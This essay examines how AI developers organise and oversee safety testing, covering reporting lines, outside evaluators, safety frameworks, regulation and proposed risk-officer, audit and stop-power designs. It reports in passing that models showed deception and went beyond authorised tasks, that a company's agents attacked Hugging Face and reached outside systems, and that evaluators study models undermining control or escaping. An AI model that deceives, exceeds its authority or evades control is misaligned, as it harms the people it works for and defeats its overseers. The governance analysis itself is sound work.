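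Access affected what METR could find. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less confident private version, in which the company's central estimate was just under two and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed a much lower figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

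Readers had to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, but a company could use it to justify hiding almost anything about its research. METR was at least free to disclose how much Anthropic had removed.

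OpenAI signed up four organisations in November for what OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. The terms differ widely:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run, and can set its own priorities within it.
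- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. That makes it more of a contractor than an outside check.

Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-level". Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argued that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for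 such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

Apollo's terms show how a company can offer access to records while restricting access to people. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell its evaluators unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a fair reason to want rumours checked before publication, but an employee worried about her own manager will probably say nothing if the company must know about the conversation first.

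### What a contract can secure

Google promised the responsibility team it moved continued access and computing, and a company can write such promises down precisely enough for somebody to check them:

| Access to | A term the company could sign | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Any version saved in training or used internally, within two days of a request | Nobody mentions an unusual version, so the assessors never ask for it |
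| Computing | A fixed monthly amount that the company cannot take back before a launch | The engineers who could help set up the tests are too busy |
| Logs | Permission to read training, monitoring and incident records | The assessors cannot tell which of a million entries matters |
| Meetings | An invitation to every safety and release review | The engineers settle the difficult questions beforehand |
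| Staff | Permission for anyone to talk to assessors without telling a manager | People keep quiet anyway |

More access raises the risk of leaks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that technical records such as code and logs support better assurance than policies and organisation charts do, but do more damage if leaked. Using the company's own staff limits that risk but makes the assurance somewhat less independent. A developer could require outside assessors to read the most sensitive records on its premises and its own machines, which is another reason to give them desks there.

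A contract cannot make engineers trust an assessor, and an assessor who works hard to earn their trust may lose some detachment. In early 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that METR depends on good relations with these companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. METR also let any company withdraw without public notice, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant.

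Working for another organisation doesn't guarantee distance from the developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Even so, a METR evaluator who annoys Anthropic's head of research doesn't need his approval for her next promotion. She may worry that METR will lose access, which puts less pressure on her personally but could affect everyone METR sends.

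Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. This is a useful way to show whether a company keeps its promises. A company's own testers could keep the same record and add how many days each request took. The record would show if a manager answers slowly before every launch, but it could not include documents the testers never learned existed.

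## Where safety work reports at AI developers today, and what the rules require

Outside evaluators such as METR now see some of the work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but employees still run most of the tests. The companies' policies sound similar, but these employees' reporting lines differ more than the policies would lead a reader to expect. In 2026 Google put its AI responsibility team under global affairs, while OpenAI put its safety teams under research. At several other developers, outsiders cannot tell who manages the testers.

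### OpenAI puts safety under research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, who had run OpenAI's safety systems for two years, was leaving the company, and Saachi Jain took over his job on an interim basis. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), citing Wired, reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety staff under a research leader.

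The arrangement keeps testers close to the people who build the models, but it gives Glaese two jobs that can conflict. If Jain's staff find a danger that delays a model, they also delay work Glaese is responsible for. For the same reason, banking supervisors advise against giving a chief risk officer a second executive job.

In August OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed publicly about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause a catastrophe, still existed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the newspaper's report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff elsewhere. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report,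 and Constantin acknowledged she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

Both accounts put one senior person in charge of biology and another in charge of cybersecurity, but they differ over whether these people still form a team. That matters because somebody has to compare the risks, decide which tests deserve scarce expert time, and notice dangers that involve more than one subject, such as a model that helps a hacker break into a company that makes DNA. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, listed a head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. The company's statement in August mentioned Jain and the subject leaders but no head of Preparedness.

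### From a test result to OpenAI's board

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what happens when, for example, automated tests suggest that a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

1. Staff put the scores, and anything that affects how to read them, into a report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, decides whether the model has crossed the company's threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as a laboratory trial.
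3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards, and the group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing it further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

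Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so a member who has become unwelcome may not be reappointed. It chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". The framework also calls for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable to ask of any adviser, but it means the safety experts take disruption into account before leadership does so again.

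The framework does not restrict whom the chief executive may designate. If he chose the vice-president of research and safety, one person would manage the testers, appoint their advisers and decide on the release. He could also choose the head of product. There is no sign that he has done either, but outsiders have little information. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* noted in April 2025 that the framework did not identify the members of the advisory group.

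The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade developers, urged OpenAI in July to remove leadership's ability to override the group. One argument for keeping the override is that the chief executive answers for the whole company, while a committee of employees with a veto could block a release for poor reasons and answer to nobody. The override is easier to defend if somebody above the chief executive hears about it, which the framework does not guarantee. It gives the board's committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask questions, but does not require leadership to report each time it rejects the group's advice. Wells Fargo's directors could also ask questions, but managers still kept important facts from them.

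The committee is somewhat independent of management. In April 2025, its chair was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer a member.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts the company's legal department in charge of updating it, including deciding which updates it needs. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a weaker term than approval. Lawyers are an obvious choice to maintain a document that exists to satisfy the law, but a lawyer worried about fines has a reason to prefer commitments the company is unlikely to break. American health regulators thought that a general counsel should not control compliance work.

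These terms may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk, but still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the rules.

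### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk report and the release plans that depend on it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, studied twelve developers' published policies and found no comparable post described in such detail. The version of Anthropic's policy they read, from May 2025, also required the officer to make sure the policy had enough resources, which gave the post some influence over budgets.

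They could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first or second line of defense. An officer who approves releases has a stake in them, like a bank's risk officer who votes on loans. If she and the chief executive must both approve a release, she also has a veto, but how freely she can use it depends on who can remove her.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust stand above these two executives. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic sent the trustees each deployment decision and the report behind it before going ahead, which gave them time to object but no veto. Their main power is choosing directors. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, trustees may not directly hold company stock, and the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything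 else.

A tester's complaint that reaches the board will therefore go to a group in which most directors were chosen by people with no direct shareholding. Few companies have such a board. But choosing directors is a slow way to influence a release. By the time the trustees replace a director who approved a dangerous model, customers will have been using it for months.

Fortune reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, one of the groups that test its models for dangerous abilities, sat in the policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder. In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new Anthropic Institute, which Clark also leads, and gave public policy a separate head. So the developer with the best governance score in the study had put some of its testers under policy leadership, the arrangement that worried Google's staff. However, Anthropic has campaigned for stricter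 AI rules, so its conflict of interest may lead it to exaggerate the dangers.

### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and G42

Less is known about the other developers, and most of what is known comes from policies that Stelling and colleagues read in 2025. Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risk. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework does not clearly define that officer's duties. Microsoft says the officer's department has helped shape new laws as well as the company's internal rules, so some policy and safety work overlaps there too.

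Meta's framework leaves decisions to a leadership team and mentions neither a risk officer nor internal audit. The framework of xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, was vague about who decides on a release and described no structured way to report risks to senior managers or the board. xAI did promise in it to protect staff who take safety concerns to government agencies.

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of four managers: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs sales or builds models. At Amazon, by contrast, testers report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice-president whose team developed the model, as well as to the chief security officer and a lawyer.

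| Developer | Who manages assurance | Who can override it | Who can reach the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Head of safety, under the vice-president of research and safety | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision | The board's safety committee can demand reports |
| Anthropic | Several teams, at least one of them in the Anthropic Institute | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Both executives report decisions; complaints about the officer go to a director |
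| Microsoft | Not clear | Designated senior executives | Internal auditors, though how far they examine AI risk is unclear |
| Meta | Not clear | A leadership team | Little or nothing described |
| xAI | Not clear | Not clear | Little or nothing described |
| G42 | Not clear; managers with risk duties receive the results | The four-manager governance board | Results go to an executive committee, with little said about directors |

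The last four rows describe the 2025 documents. Microsoft or Meta may well have a clear reporting line that it has never published.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI also scored the policies. They used 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. A developer got 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the matter, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps and 100% for an exemplary one. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed every score.

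The median score for risk governance was 20%. Anthropic came first with 49%, followed by G42 with 38% and OpenAI with 35%. Microsoft scored 25%, xAI 16%, Meta 15%, Google DeepMind 12% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, 7%. Several of the protections that banks adopted after 2008 were almost entirely missing:

| What the framework should describe | Highest score | Developers scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|
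| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 8 of 12 |
| Internal audit of AI risk | Microsoft, 50% | 7 of 12 |
| A risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | 9 of 12 |
| An oversight body besides the board | Anthropic, 75% | 10 of 12 |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | 12 of 12 |

The median score was 0% for both executive risk officers and internal audit. Anthropic and G42 each scored 25% on audit, Google DeepMind and xAI each scored 10%, and OpenAI and Meta were among the seven companies that scored 0%. Even Microsoft said only that its framework was subject to independent internal audit, which might mean that auditors check the risk controls themselves or only that they check whether staff followed the procedure.

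A developer that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would have scored 75% for governance, so companies could improve a good deal without inventing new provisions. The same approach would have scored only 39% for risk analysis. However, some of the best provisions came from companies that do not build the most capable models. A commitment such as G42's annual external audit is easier to make when no release is likely to fail the audit.

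The scores measure whether a company's document contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. OpenAI got 90% for having an advisory committee, although leadership appoints that committee and can ignore it. A company with careful practices and a thin document would score badly, while a company can get credit for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report.

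SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

None of the governance criteria covers whether the testers' manager also runs sales or lobbying, so Google could move its testers into or out of global affairs without changing its score.

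Several of these documents have since changed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally, and explained its reasons at length. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute's grades for governance and accountability that July were B for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta and F for xAI. Those grades also cover company structure and whistleblowing, and they use evidence only up to 3 June, before the reorganisations at OpenAI and Google.

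### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's documents let its leaders ignore safety advice, but the leaders chose to delay several times in the second half of 2026. In August, according to eWeek, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited concerns about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cybersecurity.

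On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so shelving GPT-6.1 delayed its next release by weeks.

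This is evidence that a bad test result can stop a release at a company whose testers report to research and whose leaders have the final say, which counts against the idea that such a reporting line makes assurance worthless. It is much weaker evidence of how well the reporting line works, because OpenAI had its own reasons to hold back this model. Customers do not want a coding agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another escape after the Hugging Face attack would have been a disaster for the company, so a head of sales might have made the same decision. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that also gave real help to someone making a weapon.

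A single shelved model would be weak evidence even without these complications. Suppose that a company with well-protected testers shelves nine in ten of the models that fail its tests, and a company with poorly protected testers shelves six in ten. Someone who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind, and then heard that it had shelved one failed model, should raise the chance that its testers are well protected from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If she instead heard that it had released one failed model, she should lower the chance from 50% to 20% (0.1 ÷ 0.5). I made up these rates, but an override is more informative than a shelving whenever both kinds of company usually shelve failed models. Companies also have strong reasons to keep overrides quiet.

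Information about safety work inside AI developers sometimes comes from people who resign. According to Digital Market Reports, by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

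The shelving of GPT-6.1 supports OpenAI's reply, but Robinson could also be right. A company can stop a bad model and still make work miserable for the people who document its risks. He worked where wording and publication are decided, so he was well placed to see any pressure on a report. But "broken" is a judgment about the whole company and doesn't identify a finding that a manager softened. Without such an example, nobody can say whether a different reporting line would have helped. People who leave in anger are also not representative of everyone who worked there, and neither are those who stay and hold shares.

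### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies by other means. The European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff.

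The code comes closer than any other AI rule to regulating reporting lines. Its Measure 8.1 has developers assign four responsibilities:

- Oversight means supervising how the company handles serious risks. A committee of the board would normally do it.
- Ownership means managing the risks. It belongs to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research or of product.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them, much like the second of the three lines. This is the closest match to what testers do.
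- Assurance, in the code's narrower sense, means telling the board whether the whole system is adequate, as an internal auditor does.

The measure also describes an arrangement that the Commission will presume to be adequate, in which the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run the activities that create the risk. The code gives research and product development as examples of such activities. A developer may choose another arrangement but must show that it works.

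If Glaese is the executive to whom OpenAI has given this responsibility, her job appears not to fit the arrangement the European code presumes. It is unclear whether she is, because OpenAI's framework names two legal entities and the board of the Irish subsidiary but no executive, and it is only the public summary of a fuller document. Google's president of global affairs fits more easily because he does not build models. The code's drafters guarded against builders judging their own work but did not mention lobbyists, so on this point the code gives more reason to question OpenAI's reporting line than Google's.

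Other terms affect a manager's powers, whoever the manager is. Developers must give risk staff appropriate resources. Evaluation teams need adequate computing, documents and access to the model. The recommended minimum time for their work is twenty business days before release, which makes it harder for a manager to leave them too little time. Developers must also let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep risk staff independent, and give them incentives to estimate risk correctly.

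That last requirement is the best legal argument against putting testers under a lobbyist or a sales chief. If a tester's bonus depended on a bill failing or a product launching, the company would struggle to argue that it was paying her to get the answer right. But the code does not specify which reporting lines are independent enough. A company could keep the lobbyist in charge, let a board committee set the testers' pay, and argue that it had complied.

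### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies its stricter duties to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a very large model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and what internal governance ensures that it does so. The law lets each developer choose its own governance but requires it to follow what it publishes, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

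A developer could therefore write that nobody in charge of sales or lobbying may manage its testers, and California could fine it for breaking that commitment. The law also gives developers a reason to avoid such definite commitments, since a company that says it "may" consult independent staff can hardly violate its framework by not consulting them. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments between February and August 2025, before the law took effect. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face these duties.

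SB 53 does more to help testers get warnings to the company's leaders. Large developers must let staff who work on catastrophic risk report serious dangers anonymously, and must give the person who reported a monthly update on the company's response. They must also share these reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. A tester in California can therefore get a warning to the board without her manager's approval, whichever department the manager runs. She can also take it to the state's attorney general or the federal authorities, and the law bars her employer from retaliating.

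These rights cover specific and substantial dangers and breaches of the law. They do little to help a tester whose manager funds the weaker of two tests or calls a worrying result inconclusive, because the tester would struggle to show that either decision was a danger to the public.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what a policy executive can tell outsiders. But large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The law does not specify who writes this summary, and a government relations department would be a natural choice.

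New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires more detailed frameworks than California's law does and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. Otherwise the two laws are much alike.

None of the three sets of rules forbids a developer from putting safety assurance under its head of policy or head of sales. The European code discourages putting it under the head of product, who usually has commercial targets, but this is only a condition of the arrangement that the Commission presumes to be adequate. Google did not need a regulator's permission under any of these rules to move its testers to global affairs, and it would not need permission to move them back.

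## Reporting lines AI developers could adopt

Since the law leaves the choice to them, AI developers could put their testers in any of six places. The table lists the usual terms for each, though a company could change most of them by contract or board vote.

| Testers work under | Who sets their pay | Who can edit findings | Access to models | Route to the board | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
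| Research | Head of research | Research managers | Best, and earliest | Through the head of research and the chief executive | Head of research, who wants the model out |
| Product or sales | Commercial executive | Commercial managers | Good near launch, poor during training | Through the executive and the chief executive | The executive, who is judged on launches |
| Policy or legal | Head of policy or general counsel | Policy, legal and communications staff | Depends on the engineers' goodwill | Through the executive, though a general counsel often attends board meetings | Usually nobody in the department |
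| Chief risk officer | The officer, whose own pay the board approves | The officer's staff | By written right | Direct, as well as through the chief executive | The officer, if the board gives her a veto |
| Internal audit | Head of audit, whose own pay a board committee sets | Head of audit | Unlimited in principle, but few auditors could use it | Direct | The board, after reading the report |
| An outside body | Another employer, perhaps out of the developer's fees | The outside body, though the developer may demand redactions | By contract | By contract | Nobody outside, unless a contract or a law says so |

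When safety testers report to the head of research, sales or policy, that one executive sets their pay, can edit their findings and largely decides what the board hears. Testers could instead report to a chief risk officer, who has fewer reasons to distort findings because she doesn't build or sell products and the board can protect her from the chief executive. Banks already have their chief risk officers report to both the board and the chief executive, although the evidence that this makes banks safer is mixed.

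Internal audit looks better still on these five points, but people who run tests every day should not work there, because an auditor who ran the virology test could not credibly tell the board whether it was any good. A large developer would do better to put its testers under a chief risk officer, have a small audit team check their work, and let outsiders reach a conclusion that nobody in the company can edit.

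### A risk officer and an auditor

Schuett (2022) describes who would belong in each of the three lines at an AI company. The first line runs from project leaders up to the executive in charge of research or product development. The second contains risk, legal and compliance staff, including a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. Lawyers who only give advice also belong in the second line, but those responsible for making a product comply belong in the first. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board's audit committee.

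He advised companies not to give second-line work to their technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because those teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. Several developers have since given their safety teams this work in published rules, so those teams almost certainly know they are responsible for it. A policy team is still likely to think its main job is something else.

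The risk officer and the head of audit tell the board different things. For example, the risk officer might report that a model stayed below the company's threshold for biological weapons, and the head of audit might add that the testers had half the computing power they asked for and that nobody tested the model without its safeguards. In his later article on internal audit, Schuett suggests that auditors examine how a company chooses its tests and challenge convenient readings of the results. Auditors who did this could catch a manager who pays for a weak test.

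Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing such a team. Employees know the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the technology and the company has to share more secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a compromise in which a head of audit on the staff brings in specialists for particular jobs and decides how much each may see. A company can also change its arrangement later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

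Audits are harder to time. An annual audit is normal for high-risk work in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three might appear between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, so auditors can't judge a hazard found shortly before a launch. They can check in advance that the tests are sound, that the rules for stopping a release are clear, and that somebody has the authority to use them. Continuous automated checks of access records and monitoring systems would fill some of the gap, but the auditors would need engineers to build them and somebody to verify that they work.

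### Auditors from outside

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal auditors alone are not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. It recommends that outside auditors examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use, and it describes four levels of audit. The first is roughly today's best practice, and the paper recommends it for every developer of the most capable models. At the second, which it recommends that the leading companies reach soon, auditors have more access and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not feasible yet, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company.

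Their rules deal with several of the powers in the table. The company may correct factual errors in a draft and respond to its conclusions, but the auditors record those responses and decide for themselves. The board receives the full report, and the public gets a summary with a statement from the auditors that it is fair. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against the company. A lead auditor may not directly own shares in the company.

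A company that chooses and pays its auditor can still choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues discuss payment by insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have good reason to want an honest audit. But their losses are capped at the policy limit, and the worst AI accidents could cost far more than that. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, new payment terms were only one part of the package that worked.

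Some of the people behind this proposal work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that could sell or carry out such audits. That doesn't make them wrong, and they openly acknowledge the shortage of auditors, estimating that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable models.

Some American states have passed laws on independent evaluation of AI developers. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois passed a law in 2026 that requires large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risk every year from 2028. California passed one that lets evaluators earn an official designation but does not require any developer to hire them.

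### A stop the chief executive cannot lift

An auditor's report does not by itself stop a developer from acting. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues write that, as far as they can see, no leading developer has described anyone outside the company who can do so. They propose a supervisor who works inside the developer but is paid from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. She could halt training runs above a stated size, releases of models above a stated level of ability, and the use of AI agents outside a closed test environment. She would not report to the chief executive, who therefore could not dismiss her.

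Stopping work would rarely be the first step. A concern would go first to a named senior person at the developer, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The independent body would have five to seven members and would also judge whether developers' public accounts of who holds these powers are adequate. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its funding, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member.

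The proposal also requires a record of every important decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone whose pay does not depend on the outcome must have had the chance to object. The public would learn who made the decision and who overrode a warning, but only the supervisor would learn who gave the warning, so that a junior employee could object safely. If something went wrong, reviewers would ask whether the decision was reasonable at the time. If they judged it by its result instead, executives would learn to avoid any decision that might look bad later, like a surgeon who protects his record by turning away very sick patients.

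Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a supervisor with the power to order a stop needs many more rules than they have written. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions. For now, they ask developers to take only the first step, which is to publish who holds each power.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of research that AI helped to produce and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they can't, they must stop developing it, and hold any release that depends on it, until they can. They may appeal. After repeated failures, their unit loses its authority to release anything. A rule like this leaves executives less room to argue, because the company agrees to the consequence before anyone knows the result.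 But it wouldn't catch a danger that the researchers fully understand and don't want to discuss.

### Ten days before launch

Suppose a developer combines these ideas. Its testers work under a chief risk officer, and the board's risk committee controls that officer's appointment, pay and dismissal. The developer also has a small internal audit team and a contract with an outside supervisor, who can halt a release for 14 days. The time limits, the test results and some of the steps are hypothetical.

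Ten days before a model's release, an evaluator tries 20 times to get the release version, with its safeguards on, to correct a flawed recipe for a known toxin. She succeeds 14 times. She records this in a register where people can add entries but never change or delete them, noting the model version, how sure she is and what would change her mind. She puts her prompts in a restricted file because a poisoner could use them. The chief risk officer, the heads of research and internal audit, the outside supervisor and her own manager all receive the entry at the same time.

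The next day a second tester, who has not read her conclusions, repeats the work and succeeds in 11 of 20 attempts. The head of research comments that few attackers would think of the trick she used. Policy staff and lawyers may also comment, under their own names. Anyone may propose a factual correction, and if the evaluator rejects it, both versions stay in the register. Nobody may edit the finding, not even the risk officer, who writes a separate assessment.

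The risk officer has 48 hours from the first entry to rate the hazard. If she misses the deadline, the finding goes to the chair of the risk committee without her. With eight days left, she rates the hazard as serious, holds the release, and tells the chief executive and the chair. A company lawyer reads the original entry, rather than a summary, to check whether the company has to tell any regulator.

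Engineers build a new filter, and with six days left it blocks all 20 of the original attempts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a filter that failed one time in ten would still block all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and the engineers had those prompts in front of them when they designed it. The risk officer asks for 60 attempts with new wording. A filter with that failure rate would block all 60 only about 0.2% of the time. But an expert has to read each answer, so the test will finish two days after the planned launch.

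The chief executive wants to launch on time. He can't lift the hold, but with five days left he asks the risk committee to override it and gives his reasons in writing. The committee meets the next day, first with him and then with only the risk officer and the head of audit. The head of audit has had no time to review the finding, but she can confirm that nobody has tampered with the register and that her team found the toxin tests sound when it checked them in the spring. The committee votes three to two to launch with the new filter. The register records each director's vote and reasons.

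An override automatically goes to the outside supervisor, who has followed the case since the first entry. With three days left before the launch, she orders an emergency stop. The company appeals to the independent body that employs her, which has two days to answer. Only that body can extend the stop. It rejects the appeal the day before the launch.

Two days after the planned launch date, the longer test finishes, and 3 of the 60 attempts have got past the filter. The engineers go back to work. The company publishes a short account saying that a safety finding delayed the release, that the committee overrode the risk officer and that the supervisor stopped the launch. The account names the directors who voted for the override but does not name the evaluator. The supervisor's decision would have been just as reasonable if all 60 attempts had failed, even though it would have delayed the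 company by at least several days for nothing.

### The same finding under policy leadership

In a contrasting case, the evaluator reports to the head of global affairs, and there is no register, hold or supervisor. Her manager asks her to confirm the result before alarming anyone, which is sensible and takes two days. He then needs help from the engineers who built the filter, but they report to the head of research and are busy with the launch, so this takes another two days.

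With six days left, the draft goes to the legal and communications departments, as is usual for sensitive documents. They replace the two testers' combined result, 25 successes in 40 attempts, with a statement that the model "can sometimes be led to give inappropriate chemistry advice". The head of global affairs is due to tell legislators in three days that voluntary testing works. Her hearing would be easier if the report were still a draft, so she asks for another round of comments. Everyone involved could defend their actions, yet on the eve of the launch the chief executive hears only that there is a known issue and that a fix is under way.

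Events could unfold differently. A head of global affairs might fear a scandal more than a delay and call the chief executive on the first day. A head of research could waste the same ten days by asking for more data. The dangers specific to policy leadership arise in the hearing and the public wording.

### What policy staff may properly do

Policy staff need to see safety findings so that they don't accidentally mislead officials. They may explain a result to a legislator, point out a sentence that a lay reader would misunderstand, and warn the testers that a regulator will ask about something they left out. They may also argue against a law that the finding seems to support. A company can believe both that its safety filter failed badly and that compulsory testing would be a poor remedy, and it has a right to say so.

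Policy staff should not change a conclusion, choose which of several results the public sees, or delay a report until after a vote. If they brief officials on a technical finding, a tester should read the briefing beforehand or attend it. The company may need to remove details that would help an attacker, but someone who is not lobbying on the subject should make that decision.

If a company keeps its testers under policy leadership anyway, several safeguards would help:

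- A board committee approves the pay, appointment and dismissal of the person who leads the testers. It also approves their budget and yearly plan of work, because a lobbyist could otherwise starve an awkward subject of money.
- Findings go into a shared register that the policy executive cannot edit, and she sees them no earlier than the risk officer or the head of research.
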